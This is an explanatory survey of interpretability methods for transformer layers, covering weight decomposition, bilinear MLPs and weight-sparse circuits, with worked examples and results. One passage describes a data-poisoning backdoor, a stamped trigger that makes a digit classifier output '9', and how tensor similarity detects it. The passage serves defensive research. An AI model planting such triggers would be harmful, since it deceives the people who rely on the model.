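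The team compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the tokens around the emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The team chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to it, and calls the example cherry-picked. The edit therefore doesn't show how often a behaviour has pieces devoted to it.

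### Attention pieces that span several heads

VPD treats attention matrices in the same way as MLP matrices. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can write to the queries of every head. The same is true of keys. For one head, the QK circuit becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

W_QK = the sum over all pairs of v_Q (u_Q · u_K) v_Kᵀ

Here v_Q and v_K are the reading vectors of a query piece and a key piece, and u_Q and u_K are the parts of their writing vectors that belong to this head. Suppose the query piece reads 2 from the current token, the key piece reads 3 from an earlier one, and u_Q · u_K is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score in the first head and 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 in the second. With rotary position encodings, u_Q · u_K also depends on the distance between the tokens.

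The second attention layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form 720 pairs. One pair is active on almost every token, and in several heads it contributes most at short distances. Removing that pair's query piece strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query pieces had no noticeable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the layer attends to recent tokens through one mechanism spread over several heads. Studying the heads one at a time would have revealed a strong "previous-token head" and several weaker ones.

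The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair draws attention to nearby punctuation in some heads and distant punctuation in others. A rarer query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with one key piece for "it" and another for words such as "there". These two pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", mostly in two heads. The detector is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

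VPD's penalties favour pieces that the model rarely needs, so they might break up a mechanism that it needs all the time. These findings partly ease that worry, because VPD kept one such mechanism whole. Its query piece for recent tokens is important on 96.7% of tokens, and its key piece on 99.8%. The results also fill the gap that transcoders leave in attention. The evidence about what the heads copy is weaker. The heads seem to read different information from the recent tokens, but the overlap between them is close to what random matrices would have.

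### A cheaper way to split

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), from August 2026, splits weights without the kind of training VPD uses. It approximates each weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly 0. Multiplying a column of A by the corresponding row of B gives a piece with one reading vector and one writing vector, as in VPD. But SWD favors pieces with few nonzero weights, while VPD favors pieces that the model needs on few tokens.

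When SWD replaced a single matrix, it preserved the model's behaviour on new text as well as transcoders did, with less than 1% of the data used to train them. One variant uses no data. SWD's circuits for particular tasks also had fewer units and connections at equal accuracy, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices at once worked only after the nonzero entries were trained further, which moves the pieces away from the original weights. A person also can't necessarily name a piece just because it has few weights.

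SWD's main attraction is that it could make weight-splitting practical for models far larger than the one VPD has been used on. Passing the same tests as a transcoder doesn't show that SWD's pieces would hold up under adversarial testing.

### The nonlinearity stays in the middle

VPD splits W_in into one set of pieces and W_out into another, and leaves the GELU neurons between them unchanged. This avoids a major weakness of transcoders, which replace the neurons with different ones. But keeping the neurons also means that no fixed number describes how strongly a piece of W_in affects a piece of W_out. A piece of W_in typically writes to many neurons, and each neuron adds up contributions from many pieces before applying GELU.

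Suppose the earlier neuron, which needs both "New" and "York" to promote "Times", uses ReLU instead of GELU. VPD could split W_in into a piece for each word, and W_out would have a piece that reads this neuron and promotes "Times". On the text "New York", removing either word's piece switches the neuron off, so both pieces are important. If only "York" is present, the neuron is off with or without the "York" piece, so that piece is unimportant.

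The importances therefore reflect the nonlinearity by showing that the "York" piece matters on some texts and not on others. But neither piece contains the rule that the "York" piece matters only after "New". A researcher would have to infer that rule by comparing texts, or find it inside the 540-million-parameter network that predicts the importances.

To connect the pieces on a given prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues use slopes. The influence of one piece on another is

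slope × activation of the first piece × its importance

where the slope leaves out routes that pass through other pieces. For "New York", this credits each word with the neuron's whole value, as slopes also do for the AND neuron. The team is clear about the limits of such graphs. A graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that links them, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

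They also made a first attempt to measure how much the pieces of W_in interact at the neurons. For two pieces with writing vectors u and u′, the interaction is

(Σ |uᵢ| |u′ᵢ| / Σ uᵢ²) × (Σ |a| |a′| / Σ a²)

The first bracket sums over neurons and measures whether the two pieces write to the same ones. The second sums over tokens and measures whether the pieces are active together. Here a and a′ are the pieces' activations times their importances. Suppose u is (1, 1, 0) and u′ is (0, 1, 1), so the first bracket is 1/2. If a is 2, 2, 0, 0 on four tokens and a′ is 0, 1, 1, 0, the second bracket is 2/8, and the interaction is 0.125. In the other direction it is 0.5, because the first piece is stronger and affects the second more than the reverse.

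In the first MLP layer, most interactions were much smaller than 1, the value of a piece's interaction with itself. Many of the large ones were between pieces that are usually important together, or involved a few pieces that interact with almost all the others. If this pattern is real, a researcher could study the nonlinearity in small groups of pieces. There is also a theoretical reason to expect it, since unrelated mechanisms that interacted at the neurons would interfere with each other's results.

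The measurement only weakly supports this, however. An average token needs only about 1% of the first layer's pieces, so most pairs are rarely active together, and their interaction would be small whatever the neurons did. The first bracket also ignores signs, so two pieces with equally large random weights on all the neurons would already score about 0.64 on it. And the formula doesn't measure whether an interaction affects the model's predictions. The second MLP layer had many more interactions than the others, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a possible sign that VPD split that layer badly. They say they can't yet tell whether the pieces will make the nonlinear part of an MLP layer understandable.

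## Do MLPs become readable if they are built differently?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all start from a trained model with MLP layers designed for performance. Researchers can also train a new model with MLP layers designed to be easier to read. Bilinear MLPs drop the elementwise nonlinearity, so they are the most direct test of whether it makes MLPs hard to read. Weight-sparse models keep the nonlinearity but set most weights to zero. Both changes have made small models easier to read, but researchers still need data to interpret them.

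### A layer made of products

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without σ:

MLP(x) = P (Wx ⊙ Vx)

W and V take the places of W_gate and W_up, and P takes the place of W_down. Neuron h reads with the vectors w_h and v_h, and its value is (w_h · x)(v_h · x). Multiplying everything out gives coordinate k of the output as

the sum over all i and j of B_kij x_i x_j, where B_kij = P_k1 W_1i V_1j + P_k2 W_2i V_2j + …

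B is a third-order tensor, which is like a matrix with three indices instead of two. Each entry gives how much the product of two input coordinates adds to one output coordinate. The tensor is computed from the weights alone and describes the layer exactly for every input, which no fixed table can do for a ReLU layer. But for a layer with 3,072 neurons and a residual stream of 768 coordinates, the tensor has about 453 million entries, while the layer has 7 million weights.

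A researcher can make the tensor smaller by choosing one output direction u, such as the direction that raises the logit of a particular word. The layer's output along u is xᵀQx, where

Q = (u · p₁) w₁v₁ᵀ + (u · p₂) w₂v₂ᵀ + …

and p_h is the vector that neuron h writes. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. It resembles the QK matrix of an attention head, except that both vectors come from the same token. For two input features with directions f and f′, the number fᵀQf′ gives their interaction, whatever else is in x.

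Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same, only the sum of the two matching entries in Q matters, and we can replace both with their average. This makes Q symmetric, so it has eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … that are ordinary real numbers. The output along u becomes

λ₁ (e₁ · x)² + λ₂ (e₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on one input direction. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the layer's output along u.

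Take a layer with one neuron that computes x₁ · x₂, so w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The matrix wvᵀ has a 1 in its top right corner and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the matching entries gives a Q with the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with the eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so

x₁x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁, x₂ | first term | second term | output |
|---|---|---|---|
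| 1, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both terms equally, and they cancel. Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggest that the layer is detecting a combination of two things. The last row shows that the plain bilinear layer gives the same output for x and −x. Adding biases, as in (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), gives the layer linear terms and removes this restriction.

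### Digits

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each digit has its own output direction, so the team could calculate an interaction matrix for each digit without any images. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, displayed as images, match the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 in two different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly match features that suggest the digit isn't a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

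Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. The leading eigenvectors were also similar across training runs that started from different random weights, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

The team also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The network has to output "true" if an image closely resembles a specific picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule for an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, the weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was an image of the 1.

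Reading the weights also exposed a flaw. When the team trained the network without adding noise to the images, the eigenvectors put a lot of weight on pixels near the edge, which real digits rarely reach. Without running the network or training anything, the team used these eigenvectors to build patterns of edge pixels that made the network misread digits. Ordinary test images would probably not have revealed the problem, because they contain almost nothing near the edge.

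### A circuit for "not"

Language is a harder test because most MLP layers in a language model don't write directly to the output. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on simple children's stories, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". In its interaction matrix, features for negation interact strongly and positively with features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the layer needs both to activate the output feature, which then turns the prediction from negative to positive.

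The two largest eigenvalues in magnitude are 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal and opposite, as for x₁ · x₂. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the one with the positive eigenvalue. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's value with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active. The team chose this circuit because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often the method finds circuits like it.

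To check more typical features, the team examined three language models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, the largest with 335 million parameters. With two eigenvectors per feature, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. The correlation was measured only on tokens where the feature was active, so the eigenvectors show roughly how strong a feature will be but may not show when it is off.

The result also depends on how long the SAE is trained. In the 16-layer model, training an SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but lowered its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. An SAE that looks almost fully trained by reconstruction error, the usual measure, may therefore give output directions that make the layer seem much more complicated than it is.

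### What the change costs

If bilinear models were much worse at predicting text, nobody would want to use them. Pearce and colleagues compared three kinds of gated MLP in language models with about 30 million parameters:

| prediction loss | bilinear | gated with ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **same amount of data** | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| **same training time** | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

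SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. The difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time, because a bilinear layer is slightly faster to compute.

Later results are similar. Logan Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models with 500 million parameters and replaced both the softmax in attention and the nonlinearity in the MLPs. These models needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss as standard transformers. Riggs lists several caveats and estimates that the true figure lies between 15% worse and 10% better. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that plain bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings, and proposes a new activation function that performs about as well as SwiGLU and keeps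 the useful structure in the weights. These changes therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly, though the models tested are much smaller than the ones people use.

Researchers may not have to train bilinear models from scratch. The nonlinearity in SwiGLU is a special case of

z / (1 + e^(−βz))

with β = 1. When β is 0, this equals z/2, which is linear, so lowering β gradually turns a SwiGLU layer into a bilinear one. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. After 400 million further tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that had the same extra training with β left at 1. The weights also change during this process, so an explanation of the converted model might not hold for the original.

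### Comparing two models exactly

Two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. One bilinear neuron can compute x₁x₂, and so can two neurons whose outputs, ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)², are added together. Comparing the weight matrices entry by entry wouldn't show that these networks are equivalent, but their symmetric tensors are identical.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, turn this into a similarity score for models built entirely from such layers. For models f and g, the score is

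average of f(x) · g(x) / √(average of |f(x)|² × average of |g(x)|²)

where x follows a standard normal distribution. The team can calculate these averages from the weights without sampling any inputs. A score of 1 means that f and g are the same function, apart from a positive constant factor.

They tested the score on a backdoor. During training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images of house numbers and labelled those images "9". The classifier learned to call 96% of stamped images a 9 and still performed normally on clean ones. The team then measured how sharply each kind of comparison separated versions of the model saved before the attack from those saved after it. A value near 0 means no separation:

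| comparison | separation |
|---|---|
| **outputs on clean images** | 0.09 |
| **weights, entry by entry** | 0.15 |
| **tensor similarity** | 0.24 |
| **tensor similarity for the digit 9 only** | 0.43 |
| **outputs on stamped images** | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, and it also points to the digit that the attack affects. But the test used versions from before the attack for comparison, which someone who downloads a suspicious model may not have. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say that their work better shows how to detect a change than how to find the parts responsible. The one language model they studied had two attention layers and no MLPs.

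### What bilinear layers don't solve

Pearce and colleagues point out that their method usually needs meaningful output directions to start from. A digit classifier has one for each digit, but in the middle of a language model they had to get them from SAEs, which depend on a dataset. A researcher can then use the weights to explain how the layer computes a feature, but which features they study still depends on the data.

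An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes an earlier digit model in which one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched 1s at two different slants. Its positive part matched one slant and its negative part matched the other, and squaring removed the difference in sign.

Superposition makes this worse because features in superposition are not at right angles to each other, so eigenvectors, which always are, can't match them all. Suppose the output along u is (f₁ · x)² + (f₂ · x)², where f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The eigenvectors are about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The first is halfway between the two features, and the second is proportional to their difference. The decomposition gives the right output for every x, but neither eigenvector is one of the features. Pearce and colleagues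 suggest replacing eigenvectors with a sparse dictionary, whose directions wouldn't have to be at right angles.

Depth also makes these models harder to read. In a model made only of bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the last layer can be used as an output direction for the layer before it. With 300 eigenvectors per direction, two layers give 90,000 eigenvectors for every digit, and a third layer would give 27 million. The degree of the polynomial also doubles with each layer, so 12 bilinear layers can produce terms that are products of 4,096 inputs. Adding attention makes the terms even more complicated.

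There has been little other work of this kind. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) discusses only three substantive studies on interpretability, one of them on bilinear MLPs. Another, TensorLens, represents a whole ordinary transformer as a single tensor. But that tensor depends on the input, so it has to be recalculated for each text, like the Jacobian of an MLP layer.

### Polynomials for ordinary MLPs

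The polynomials that Belrose and Rigg fit to ordinary MLPs offer some of the same advantages without changing the architecture. For a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, the best linear fit is

W_out D̄ W_in x + a constant

where D̄ is a diagonal matrix with the probability that each neuron is on. It is the matrix W_out D(x) W_in with each switch replaced by its average.

The layer that outputs |x| shows why a linear fit may not be enough. Each of its two neurons is on half the time, so the slope is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the best linear fit is a constant. For a standard normal x, the best quadratic fit is about 0.40 + 0.40x², which explains 88% of the variance. It gives 1.99 at x = 2, but 0.40 instead of 0 at x = 0, and 6.8 instead of 4 at x = 4. One can split the quadratic part into eigenvectors, as with a bilinear layer, but these describe the fit and not the MLP itself.

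Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the practical limit because the number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. Even for 784-pixel images, a quadratic has about 308,000 squares and pairwise products. Their exact formula for realistic inputs required too much computation, so they obtained the close quadratic fit to their digit classifier by starting from a simpler formula and adjusting the result with further training on artificial digits. They suggest applying the method to transformer MLPs but did not test it on them.

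### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the nonlinearities but removed most of the weights. They trained transformers with GELU neurons on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many coordinates.

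The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other units that could perform it with the rest fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the units in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model needed them.

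The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn the opening mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the team is optimistic that someone could have found it from the weights without first choosing the task.

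A second circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would output one closing bracket where two were needed. The error occurred both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence than finding a small circuit. But the main parts of this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other parts that the team left out have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

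Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Some units still have several meanings, especially in harder tasks.

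The researchers have therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with extra layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. They call this result preliminary.

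### Small circuits can be wrong

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then asked whether these circuits showed what the models were doing.

One test applied the search to a nonsense task. After text such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The search found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built the circuit from parts that do other things.

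Units also changed roles when the search removed the others. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit. In the pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining units carried information only from names.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that was accurate enough. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 81%, so it wasn't choosing the opposite of the second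 name's gender.

Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Unlike the original search, Drori's set the removed units to zero instead of their averages. Using averages might give more faithful circuits, but in these models those circuits would need about 100 units even to choose between "he" and "she". A comment on the post recommends letting an adversary choose which of the other units to remove, as adversarial parameter decomposition does. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism, since it led to a correct prediction of a failure in the complete model.

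### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also avoid misleading circuits by not choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a short description can predict where a single MLP weight matters across the full range of text a model was trained on.

They set one weight to zero and find the tokens where this changes the model's predictions most. A language model reads these examples and writes up to 100 short programs, each of which tries to pick out the affected tokens. One such program simply checks whether the current word is "import" or "from". To test a program, they switch the weight off everywhere except on the tokens it picks, and then do the reverse:

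recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the program says − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

inverse = the same, with the weight on only where the program doesn't say

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it on the chosen tokens lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on all the other tokens instead lowers the loss only to 2.0095, the inverse is 0.05. The program's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight passes if its best program scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens.

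The strictest count includes only weights that reliably pass on ten new samples of text:

| model | passes on the original text | passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| **Gao and colleagues' sparse model** | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| **Drori's sparse model** | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| **Drori's ordinary model** | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| **Pythia-70M, an ordinary model** | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These figures leave out weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Sparse training raised the share of describable weights about sixfold, though most nonzero weights still failed. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points on the looser test but did not change the ranking of the four models.

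The descriptions can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of those weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits.

But each description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. The programs also mostly check one word or its immediate neighbours, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". The true share of describable weights could therefore be higher.

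### Fewer products or fewer inputs

The bilinear and sparse models test different explanations of why MLP layers are hard to read. A bilinear layer removes the elementwise nonlinearity but not superposition. Researchers can then calculate exactly how any two features interact, but they still need to find the features, and the eigenvectors may each combine several features.

A weight-sparse layer keeps the nonlinearity but gives each neuron few inputs. If a neuron has nine input weights, a person can work out which combinations turn it on, such as "New" and "York" together. This suggests that the nonlinearity is much easier to understand when few features feed into each neuron. But Gao and colleagues also made the attention layers sparse and limited the activations, and either change could account for part of the improvement.
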